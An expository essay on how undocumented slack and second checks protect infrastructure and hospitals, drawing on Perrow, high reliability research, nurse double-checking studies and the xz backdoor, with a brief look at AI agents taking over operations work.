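# Undocumented slack in infrastructure and what happens to it when AI agents run operations

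## Slack, redundancy and coupling in infrastructure

Slack in infrastructure is time, capacity, copies or attention that normal operation doesn't need but that can absorb a failure. Much of it is deliberate, such as backup generators, spare servers and more staff than a quiet night requires. Some of it exists by accident and appears in no design document, contract or procedure. Since the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, sociologists, psychologists and engineers have argued about how much such margins protect hazardous systems. Their argument has a new application now that AI systems are taking over parts of *operations*, the daily work of running, changing, repairing and restoring a live system.

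In an invented example, a payment company loses its main database on a Friday night. Its engineers discover that a configuration change eight months earlier made the nightly backups unreadable and corrupted the spare database in the second data centre. Then one of them remembers that she copied the whole database three weeks ago to try out a reporting tool and never deleted the copy. As she prepares to restore from it, a colleague glances at her screen and sees that her command points at the wrong server. The database vendor is only required to reply by Monday, but one of its engineers stays on the phone until four in the morning and helps her rebuild the missing three weeks from transaction logs. Card payments resume on Saturday afternoon.

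The company had planned its backups and spare database as *redundancy*, meaning a second component, copy or person able to do the job if the first fails. It lost both to a *common-cause failure*, one event that disables several supposedly separate protections at once. It recovered through *hidden slack*, which is slack that no design document, contract or procedure records, so nobody has the job of maintaining it. If someone had cleared out old files on the Thursday, they would have deleted the copy, and nobody would have had grounds to object.

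A human check, an old copy and a vendor's help all contributed to the rescue. The colleague made an *independent check*, one made by someone who has not heard the first person's answer. If the engineer had asked "this goes to the standby machine, all right?", the check would have been *primed*, and the colleague might have just agreed. The copy survived because it was not connected to the machinery that ruined the official backups, but this also left it three weeks out of date. The vendor's engineer knew things the company did not and was willing to help unpaid.

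The copy and the vendor's help were also *recovery layers*, a term for anything that can limit or reverse the harm after a failure has begun, whether or not anyone planned it. Recovery layers act on *severity*, the harm an incident causes, as distinct from how often such incidents occur. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, give the usual formula that joins the two:

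risk of the system = Σ C(sᵢ) × Pr(sᵢ)

The sum runs over every accident sequence sᵢ that the analysts consider; Pr is the probability of the sequence and C is its consequence. The old copy did not change Pr, because nobody thought of it until the database had already failed, but it lowered C, perhaps from weeks without card payments to a night and a morning. An analyst who counted only the planned protections would have greatly overestimated C for that company, and one who estimated C from the company's past incidents would have included the hidden slack without knowing it.

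### Complexity and coupling

The American sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on Three Mile Island and developed his analysis into normal accident theory in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that the way parts connect in some systems makes serious accidents inevitable, however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they can still be rare.

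Perrow's model case was Three Mile Island, and his *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes the trap that its operators fell into. When a reactor of that type loses coolant, emergency pumps force in water at high pressure. Pressure can then rise in one vessel, the pressurizer, while it falls in the core. Operators who fear that the pressurizer will fill up throttle back the pumps, which starves the core of cooling. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures behind the accident, three of which had happened before, and judges that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Over half the core melted. He adds that all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident. If no procedure provided for this person's arrival, it was a form of hidden slack.

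The theory has two dimensions. Systems have *interactive complexity* when their parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has a lot of it. An assembly line has little, since a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Systems have *tight coupling* when one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have little time or room to intervene. A summary of *Normal Accidents* by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, describes tightly coupled processes as those that must finish within a certain period once started. By that test, hospitals are tightly coupled, but most other health care organisations are not.

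Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. Perrow classes dams as tightly coupled but simple, because a failure is easy to understand even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find another teacher, reverse a bad decision or let students take courses in a different order. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and each property makes the other worse. Operators need time to understand a complex failure, and tight coupling leaves them too little.

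Slack loosens coupling. A spare tank, a week's stock or a second supplier delays the next failure in a chain or prevents it. The interactions stay as obscure as before, but people have time to investigate, and to try again if their first fix is wrong. Perrow lists "slack, reserve time, and resources" as features of loosely coupled systems, and observes that one part of such a system can absorb most of a disturbance and protect the others.

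In his later list of the characteristics of loosely and tightly coupled systems, Perrow describes the buffers, redundancies and substitutes in loosely coupled systems as "fortuitously available", whereas in tightly coupled systems designers have to build them in, and whatever they did not think of will be missing. This seems to imply, though Perrow does not draw this conclusion himself, that a company can tighten the coupling of its systems without changing their design, just by removing buffers and substitutes that were there by chance.

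Slack costs money, and it also hides warnings, because a near miss that it absorbs is easy to forget. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had throttled the same pumps in the same circumstances. That plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, the operators found the faulty valve in time, and the core was not damaged. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer investigated and proposed warning every plant with the equipment. His memo circulated for months, and the matter ended with an ambiguous remark at a water cooler. Perrow argues that the industry's companies and regulators were only loosely coupled, so a disturbance at one plant did not reach the next. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) recommends splitting systems into units with monitored links between them, which would keep the units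 separate but let signals through, and he accepts that this is less efficient.

### The high reliability reply

Some organisations rarely have disasters even though the systems they run look complex and tightly coupled. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) came from a study of three such systems: a Californian utility's grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. This work and that of the psychologist Karl Weick became known as high reliability theory.

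Aircraft carriers puzzled the researchers most, because the crews were young, nearly everyone was replaced every forty months or so, and the researchers found no manual that explained how to run the entire operation. They saw people watching one another's work. Four engines hold the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and crew members in separate compartments set the engines to match the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may listen on the radio net as the crews repeat the settings. Experienced listeners do not follow every word but react when something departs from the pattern they expect. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, with about a million individual settings, and its records showed no aircraft lost because of a wrong setting.

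The Navy did not document setting errors that somebody corrected in time, so the figures show how seldom the whole arrangement failed but not how often the listeners prevented a failure. Anyone who wants to measure informal checks will face the same gap.

Rochlin and colleagues distinguish several ways to get redundancy on a carrier, which has no room for spare departments. Two units can have the same or overlapping functions. Units can normally work below capacity, so that the rest can take over the tasks of one that drops out. People can also learn a second job well enough to do it in an emergency, which takes little space but a lot of training. The carriers relied mostly on this last method.

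Authority on the carriers also shifted with the situation. The Navy is formally a steep hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, and was not punished for being wrong. Researchers in this school call the principle deference to expertise, meaning that in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank. The principle was meant to answer a dilemma in Perrow's theory. He argues that tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, because only people there can see the whole system, while complexity requires local decisions, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He doubts that any organisation can do both, but the carriers appeared to switch between the two as the work required.

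Scott Sagan, a political scientist, put the two theories to a test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He went through accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, an organisation with every reason to be reliable, and asked which theory explained them better. As Perrow reports the result, high reliability theory came off worse. Sagan found that training was ineffective, that units often failed to learn from accidents, and that safety lost out to group interests and pressure to produce. Perrow took these findings as an extension of his own theory. (Sagan later argued that redundancy itself can make a system less safe.)

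Another answer questions whether the carriers were a fair test. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, with separate sectors and ample distance between aircraft. The researchers went aboard the carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft or cancel flying in bad weather. Dulac and colleagues also quote high reliability researchers who describe organisations with "nearly full knowledge" of their technology, which would rule out interactive complexity by definition. This last point is weaker than it looks, because Rochlin and colleagues write that nobody on or off the ship could know the content and sequence of every task. The crews may have understood the machinery thoroughly but hardly understood the coordination.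 According to *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the high reliability school, the units in the original research were parts of larger organisations and not necessarily representative of them.

The point about coupling seems right, and it narrows what the carrier study shows. Overlapping roles and mutual watching catch errors where the crew can wave an aircraft off and let it come round again. The study gives much less reason to expect them to work in a system that cannot pause. On this reading, the high reliability researchers had found useful slack, some of it in the crew's habits and some in the airspace that gave aircraft room to circle and try again.

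### Accidents with known causes

Both schools tend to attribute the worst accidents to surprise, but many critics think surprise has little to do with them. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call it a misconception that disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* came from unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew of the hazards beforehand, and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that normal accident theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are too vague to determine which ones.

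Perrow concedes in the encyclopedia entry that none of those three disasters was a true system accident. People made large mistakes in every case, he writes, and all three were avoidable. He defends the theory on narrower ground, arguing that warnings can be recognised only in retrospect. American utilities were sending their regulator about 2,000 event reports a year at the time of Three Mile Island, and alarms always outnumber accidents. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, but nobody investigates the plants that had A and B and no accident. Some unrecognised condition C may have made the difference.

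That argument deserves more attention than Perrow gives it, because condition C could be the absence of hidden slack. If a plant has two known faults and a watchful colleague prevents an accident, there is no investigation, and nobody records what the colleague did.

The failure of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the last days of the Gulf War fits this pattern closely. A Scud missile hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on software in military accidents, traces the failure to a timing error that made the battery's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. The article concludes that the accident was not "normal", since people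 understood the cause and a fix existed, and that seems fair. But the error stayed small only as long as crews restarted the computer often enough, so the specialists were relying on a protection that existed only as a habit in another organisation.

So the objection reduces the number of accidents that Perrow's theory explains, but it doesn't change the role of slack. Unrecorded margins can cover for a fault that specialists have listed but put off fixing just as well as for one nobody has imagined.

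### Work as imagined and work as done

Perrow ends his encyclopedia entry with what he thinks his theory neglected. Many computers failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated, which persuaded him that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He proposed studying how systems recover along paths that no engineer planned and that operators, and even customers, discover. Later events are less reassuring about coupling. *Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025) uses as its benchmark the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, when a breakdown in one layer at one company cut off critical services at many seemingly unrelated companies. The comparison with 2000 is loose, because many people had spent years repairing the software before then and were watching for trouble that night.

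Resilience engineering studies the kind of recovery that Perrow had in mind. The field took shape in the early 2000s around Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who had studied people working with machines, and Richard Cook, an anaesthesiologist who also worked on software. Cook's short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* argues that large systems always run with some of their parts broken and that practitioners keep them going by constant small adjustments. Paglioni and colleagues contrast resilience, which concerns what happens after something fails, with reliability, the probability that a system does not fail in a given period. A design that maximises reliability may suit normal operation so closely that it is brittle when something unexpected occurs, and nobody learns how well a system recovers until it fails.

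The field's central term is *adaptive capacity*, the ability of people and organisations to change what they do when events go beyond the plan. Woods stresses that they have to use it early, because a team already working at its limit has no capacity left to adapt. Adaptive capacity therefore depends on slack, above all spare attention. He also summarises a 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. In these cases the pilots adapted, doing much to resolve the misbehaviour of automated systems by reconfiguring them in flight, while the automation sometimes counteracted or overruled their attempts. The study can't show how often pilots succeed, because it covers only cases in which something went wrong.

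Hollnagel's distinction between *work as imagined* and *work as done* also matters for hidden slack. Work as imagined is how designers, managers and procedure writers suppose people do a job. Work as done is what people actually do, with missing tools, conflicting instructions and too little time. The gap between them need not be misconduct, because no procedure foresees every circumstance. On the carriers, manuals described single tasks in detail but rarely explained how to fit them together, and Rochlin and colleagues concluded that the ship in operation was the only reliable manual. They also watched the crew of the USS *Carl Vinson* try to introduce a computer system called ZOG. To work as its designers intended, ZOG needed almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations, which someone would have had to collect and type in. In retrospect, the researchers thought this was close to impossible.

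Work-to-rule strikes are a rough test of how wide the gap is between the written rules and the actual work. Workers stay on the job but do only what the rules require, which could not hurt an employer if the rules fully described the work. In July 1968 the American air traffic controllers' union PATCO told its members to keep strictly to the official separation between aircraft, and long delays followed. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes a similar action at the machinery maker Caterpillar, where workers dropped the quicker methods they had devised and returned to the engineers' procedures, knowing this would slow the work and lower its quality.

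These cases are direct evidence about output but only indirect evidence about safety. Strikers have a motive to pick the most obstructive reading of a rule. The controllers had presumably been achieving their usual throughput by cutting into the deliberately cautious margin in the separation rules. Informal practice can therefore use up slack as well as supply it, as in Jens Rasmussen's model of drift towards accidents. Some customs protect nothing, but to an outsider they can look the same as vital ones. *Organizing for Reliability* repeats an old army story about a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain, until a veteran of the First World War recognised it as a leftover from holding the horses.

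An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by issuing commands to other software. In late 2026, agents do a growing part of the work that on-call engineers used to do alone. Microsoft announced its Azure SRE Agent in May 2025, and Amazon Web Services announced its DevOps Agent that December. Both respond to an alert by searching logs, measurements and recent changes for the cause, then proposing a repair. Microsoft's can also carry out the repair once a person approves it. Woods expects misbehaviour to have greater consequences as people delegate more authority to more capable agents. He revives the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act correctly according to their model of the world even when the world has changed. An agent following the payment company's recovery procedure would have found only the two listed backups, both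 broken. It might then have searched every disk it could access and found the engineer's copy before she remembered it. If it had been told to free up storage the day before, though, it might have deleted that copy.

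## Second checks by people

The payment company's engineer was about to restore her copy to the wrong server when a colleague saw the command on her screen. A second check like this seems very effective in a simple calculation. Suppose she misses 10% of the dangerous mistakes in her own commands, and a colleague who reads them also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of the mistakes (0.1 × 0.1) get past both of them, so a few minutes of the colleague's time would stop nine-tenths of the mistakes she lets through.

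In practice, people who work together tend to miss the same things. Both engineers may have learned the system from the same outdated diagram, or a badly chosen server name may mislead them both. Reliability engineers allow for this with a number β (beta), the share of one checker's misses that come from a cause that also blinds the other. If each checker misses a fraction p of the errors, the fraction that both miss is approximately

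βp + ((1−β)p)²

Here βp covers misses with a shared cause, and the squared part covers cases where both checkers miss the error for separate reasons. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the total is 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 2.6%. This is much lower than 10%, but it is more than two and a half times the 1% expected if the misses were unrelated, and the shared cause accounts for about three-quarters of it. Correcting the diagram would reduce the total more than adding a third checker, which would only bring it down to about 2.05%, because extra checkers can't reduce it below βp.

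The overlap can also be expressed as an effective number of independent checkers:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of checkers and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the misses of any two of them. If their misses are unrelated, ρ is 0. If they always miss the same errors, ρ is 1, and any number of them count as one. The formula comes from the statistics of averages, where the average of ten measurements that share part of their error may be no more accurate than the average of three or four unrelated ones. In the example above, ρ is the excess of joint misses over 1%, divided by p(1−p), which gives 0.0164/0.09, or about 0.18. The two engineers therefore count as 1.7 checkers. Ten people with the same correlation would count as 3.8, and no number of checkers with this correlation, human or AI, could count as more than 1/ρ, about 5.5. The effective number is only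 a rough guide to how much separate information the checkers bring. Using it as an exponent to estimate the rate of joint misses would give 0.1 to the power of 1.7, or 2.0%, which is too low.

Hiding the first checker's answer from the second reduces ρ but doesn't bring it to zero, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 90% of errors are easy to see and 10% are hard, and each checker misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each then misses 10% of all errors on average. Even if the two checkers never communicate, about 3.3% of errors will get past both, nearly all of them hard ones. If their misses were statistically independent, only 1% would.

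### Sagan's three reasons

All these formulas assume that people behave the same however many others are checking. Scott Sagan challenged that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 2001, many people had called for more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards might make a plant less secure: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

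Common-mode error is another name for common-cause failure, but Sagan also argued that an extra component can itself disable all the others, whereas in the β formula a useless extra checker does no harm. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, explains this with aircraft engines. A plane that can fly on one engine is safer with two, but each added engine could also start a fire that destroys the aircraft. Suppose, with invented figures, that on any flight an engine has one chance in a thousand of stopping and two chances in a million of catching fire. The plane's total risk is then about five in a million with two engines and eight in a million with four. Similarly, a plant that hires more guards has more chances of hiring an insider who helps attackers.

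Shirking means that people do less because they expect others to do the job. Sagan illustrated it with a model in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In a reply in the same journal, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) showed how much the result depends on subtracting a fixed amount. Bunn multiplied instead, so that each additional guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

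| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% per added guard | Each keeps 95% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the best force is two guards, and a force of six is worthless. Under Bunn's milder assumption, multiplication, a plant can keep adding guards with little risk. Bunn considers this more plausible because so many sites employ large guard forces, but notes that there are no public data on the real curve. Extra guards can also make each guard more effective, since guards who expect to be outgunned may run. A larger force can also put two people on any task in which a single traitor could cause a catastrophe.

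In both of the first columns, a second person helps, which matters because most checks involve only two people. Only severe shirking would cancel that gain. In the engineers' case, with β at 0.2, shirking would have to raise each person's miss rate from 10% to about 27% for the pair to do no better than one engineer working alone.

Overcompensation means responding to extra safety by operating with more risk. A team whose changes all go through a second reader might attempt a change on a Friday evening that nobody would have risked alone. Watson and Sides, in *Check Mate*, describe a more formal version of this. Operators in high-hazard industries sometimes claim human checks in a safety case, the document they use to argue that a plant is safe enough to run, although there is little evidence that the checks work. If an operator leaves out another barrier because of that claim, a weak check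 makes the plant more dangerous than it would have been with no check.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms in a computer model where officials hire guards whenever the public feels unsafe. Common-mode error reduced security as the force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. These results support Sagan's argument less than they seem to, because the model keeps the capacity to supervise guards fixed as their number grows, so every hire makes infiltration more likely. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how large any of the effects are.

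### Checking in pairs

People put less effort into a task when they share it. Sagan calls this shirking, and psychologists call it *social loafing*. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people, alone or with a partner, did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Partners who were told that only the team's result would count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and their combined score was no better than one person's. Partners who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

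If the partners' misses had been unrelated, two people who each found 25% fewer failures because of loafing should still have found more together than one person working alone, unless people working alone were already finding nearly nine failures in ten. So the partners probably also missed many of the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect the remaining advantage. The result for individual feedback is encouraging because it suggests that loafing depends on how an organisation assigns responsibility and is not inevitable when people work in pairs.

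McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, looked for studies in every industry except healthcare. They found nine: two from aviation, three from chemical manufacturing, and four from psychology laboratories, where the tasks were proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of the studies. Most of the studies were of fair quality, and nine is very few for a practice that high-hazard industries have used for decades.

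Whether two people check independently or together also seems to matter. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, gave 198 people a 32-minute simulation in which pairs had to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants did better when they only had to match one item against another than when they had to analyse a situation, and interruptions made no measurable difference. Because the study compared two kinds of pair, it supports independent checking but doesn't show whether either kind is more accurate than one careful person.

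### Medication checks on the ward

Hospitals have produced by far the most evidence on second checks. Many require two nurses to verify certain drugs before one of them gives the dose. According to *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), the practice began in American hospitals in the 1960s, when they borrowed the principle of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it worked for people. Johanna Westbrook leads a research group at Macquarie University in Sydney and now campaigns to end mandatory double-checking.

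For their 2021 study, Westbrook and her colleagues followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Trained observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know whether anyone had double-checked the dose then compared it with the patient's chart. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for most drugs and set out the procedure for nurses in a flow chart, with an explicit instruction not to tell each other what they expected to find.

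The policy covered 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of them (1.0%) independently. Another 92.5% received a primed check, in which one nurse told the other something about what she should see, and the remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none. The observers counted 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. (These rates are high because the observers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing, and one dose could involve several.) After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where 1 would mean that double-checking made no difference.

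For the other 1,577 doses, mostly lower-risk products such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, a second check was optional. Nurses asked for one in 416 cases. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for doses without a second check (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95), and the errors were potentially less serious. These results could suggest that second checks work when nurses choose them but become a formality when a rule requires them, though they don't establish this.

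The data do not establish that, because nurses chose which doses to check. They checked more often when they were not multitasking, so they may have made fewer errors on those doses even without the check. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and a dozen other factors, but not for whatever made a nurse uneasy about a particular dose. If nurses sought help with the doses they were most likely to get wrong, the true benefit was larger than estimated. The two odds ratios are also not clearly different, since 0.71 lies well inside the interval around 0.89. Independent checking can't explain the gap between them, because only seven of the 416 voluntary checks were independent.

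The study is much stronger evidence about how nurses check than about whether checking works. A well-written policy, with compliance above 90%, had produced almost none of the checks it described. English hospitals seem to have a similar problem. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, obtained usable policies from 82 hospital trusts, which run hospitals in the National Health Service. All of the policies required double-checks for at least some drugs and 63% stated that the checks must be independent, but only 26% explained how to do an independent check or why independence matters. Of the 48 medication safety officers who answered a survey, 4% thought that staff always followed the policy. One officer said that staff usually ask "can you check this morphine?", whereas an independent check would begin with "what is this?"

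Workload is part of the explanation. In Sydney, a second check took the checking nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* summarises interviews with 27 Dutch nurses, who also cited staff shortages, frequent interruptions and doubts about whether checking works. Yet hospitals keep adding to the list of drugs that need two nurses. Halligan and colleagues suggest that they do so in response to local accidents, as when a trust adds intravenous fluids to its policy after an error with one. They also note that checks deter theft of opioids and similar drugs, and that nurses in an earlier study found it reassuring to share the responsibility.

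### Trials of independent checking

Nurses on the wards almost never checked independently, so researchers had to create the conditions for it in a simulation. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) assigned pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks. Double-checking helped, but most pairs still missed the planted error: seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught it, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. In some cases a nurse voiced a doubt and her partner wrongly reassured her or hurried her along.

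Westbrook's group published a larger simulation in March 2026, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals working in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions. Every pair did some single-checking and some independent double-checking, and the researchers randomised the order and the sets of medicines. Across 1,160 doses there were 640 chances to detect an error. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors and pairs found 77.7%. The adjusted detection rate was 11% higher for pairs, with a confidence interval from 1% to 21%.

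Only experienced nurses showed this benefit. Among those with at least five years of clinical experience, detection rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Among less experienced nurses, it was 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

The formulas from the start of this section apply only roughly to these results, because they treat both nurses in a pair as equally good. Experienced nurses missed 36.8% of the errors when working alone. If two such nurses' misses were unrelated, a pair would miss 13.5%. Pairs missed 17.5%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.3, but the difference from 13.5% is small enough to be chance. No value of β fits the less experienced nurses, because their pairs did worse than single nurses. Even partners who always missed the same errors should do no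 worse than one nurse alone, so either the difference is chance or pairing made each nurse check less well.

There is direct evidence that it did. The researchers compared how often each nurse detected errors when checking alone and when checking first in a pair, knowing that someone would check after her. Less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors alone. In her 2026 article, Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. This can only refer to the individual nurse, because the pairs as a whole detected more. A reader could easily conclude that independent checking had failed, when for experienced nurses it had worked nearly as well as expected from the arithmetic.

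It is less certain that independent checks would work on a ward. The simulation offered more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses, and the nurses knew that researchers were watching. A nurse who has checked two hundred correct doses in a row has less reason to check the next one carefully. Most participants also said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward, which is consistent with the 1.0% that the researchers had observed in Sydney.

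### Removing the mandatory check

Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Grand Rapids, Michigan, went further and dropped the rule in its 24-bed paediatric intensive care unit. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes how this happened. The hospital had tried at least four times in five years to get nurses to follow the double-check procedure, but error rates did not change appreciably. When a nurse scanned a high-risk drug, the computer locked until a second nurse signed. Finding one took 7.5 minutes on average and up to 32, while the patient waited and the first nurse could not use the computer.

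The team attributed the failure to social loafing and to Erik Hollnagel's efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, in which people under pressure save effort wherever they believe someone else will be thorough. In the first year without mandatory checks, the error rate for the drugs concerned fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. Nurses spent 95% less time looking for a colleague, which saved about five hours of nursing time a day.

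The complete results, published in 2024, cover 37,968 doses of high-risk drugs given to 4,417 children over 40 months, before and after the change. Reported medication errors, deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly between the two periods, so the fall in the first year probably either happened by chance or did not last. A double-check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.94 minutes for a single check. The proportion of nurses who preferred single checks rose from 59% to 94%.

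These results are reassuring, but they have limits. The study compared one unit with itself at different times, without randomisation, and counted only the errors that staff reported. The hospital also excluded chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition from the pilot. Observers in Sydney recorded 72 errors per 100 high-risk doses, while the reported rate in Michigan was about one per 100. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap, and without a second nurse there is one less person who might have reported an error. *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024), a commentary for hospital staff from Patient Safety Solutions, notes that computers now calculate most doses and barcode scanners confirm that the drug matches the order. The second nurse may therefore have been duplicating a machine's check, and a hospital without scanners could not count on the same result.

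The hospital had stopped requiring double-checks, but nurses could still call a colleague when they were unsure, and a year later 92% of them said they felt encouraged to ask questions. The study therefore tested a change from checking every dose to checking when a nurse had doubts. Such checks take little time, but they only catch errors that someone is unsure about, and they require a colleague with a few minutes to spare. If a hospital used the five hours saved each day to cut staff, nurses might have nobody to ask.

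Earlier research doesn't settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of thirteen studies, rated three as good. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses complied. No study in the review examined harm to patients. An older randomised trial on real wards found fewer errors with double-checking, 2.12 per 1,000 doses against 2.98. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, those that double-checked preparation only for high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check were not clearly worse than those that checked every drug, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the checking. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year English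 programme that should provide better evidence. It began in January 2025 and is to end with a trial that introduces single-checking to different groups at different times and compares harm and cost.

On the present evidence, mandatory checks as nurses usually perform them prevent few errors, if any. Independent checks by experienced people probably prevent a substantial number, but hospitals have rarely managed to get them done. The fact that a procedure requires a check is therefore poor evidence that the check protects anyone. The payment company could have required two signatures on every restore and still have depended on the colleague who happened to look.

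### Noticing without being asked

The colleague glanced at the engineer's screen without a rule or request to check it, so nobody had told her what to expect, and she had no partner to leave the work to. Similarly, the listeners on the aircraft carriers' radio net reacted to a setting that sounded wrong. In a hospital case described by Patient Safety Solutions, a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin for a patient who needed 10. The nurse scanned the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer confirmed that everything matched the order, but it did not check whether the order was normal. The nurse had a sense of what a normal order looked like, and after giving the injection she began to feel that the dose was too large. She took blood for an urgent sugar test and gave glucose. The test confirmed that the patient's blood sugar was low.

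In the best-known recent case, Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, announced on 29 March 2024 that someone had planted a backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. The backdoor targeted ssh, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. In his announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described noticing "a few odd symptoms" over the preceding weeks. Logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer, and Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was reporting unexpected errors. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with the version of xz packaged by Debian, a Linux distribution, and then found that the backdoor came from the xz project itself.

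The attacker had prepared for the checks that people normally make. OSnews notes that the code came from a regular contributor, so people trusted it as they would a known colleague's work. Most of it was in two compressed files disguised as test data. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that a person who inspected the public repository would have seen nothing wrong, because the files that activated the backdoor were only in the packaged releases that distributions downloaded. Ten reviewers of the repository would all have missed it for the same reason. The attacker had therefore made β in the formula close to 1.

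Freund's observation did not share that cause. The attacker had hidden the code from readers but not the time it took to run, which Freund was paying attention to. An unplanned check can catch what a planned one misses, even when the person making it is no more careful, because it tends to rely on a different signal. An attacker or designer who doesn't know about the check can't allow for it. The same applies to accidents, since planned checks usually cover failures that somebody has already imagined.

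Chance played a large part in the discovery, which OSnews calls "more or less" an accident. But it also depended on conditions that an employer can provide or take away. Freund knew roughly how long a login should take, had the skill to trace a half-second delay into another project's code, and had time to do so even though the delay affected nobody's work. A developer with many urgent tasks would have had good reason to ignore it. Freund could also publish the finding on a mailing list where the people responsible for Linux distributions would act on it within hours.

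People sometimes miss a problem, and those who see it do not always act on it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted hazards, only 60% noticed that the patient's wristband did not match the medical record. Some of those who saw a recorded opioid allergy went ahead with the drug anyway, because they doubted the record or knew that the patient had tolerated opioids before. Most odd signals are harmless, and people who have learned this from experience sometimes dismiss a signal of a real problem.

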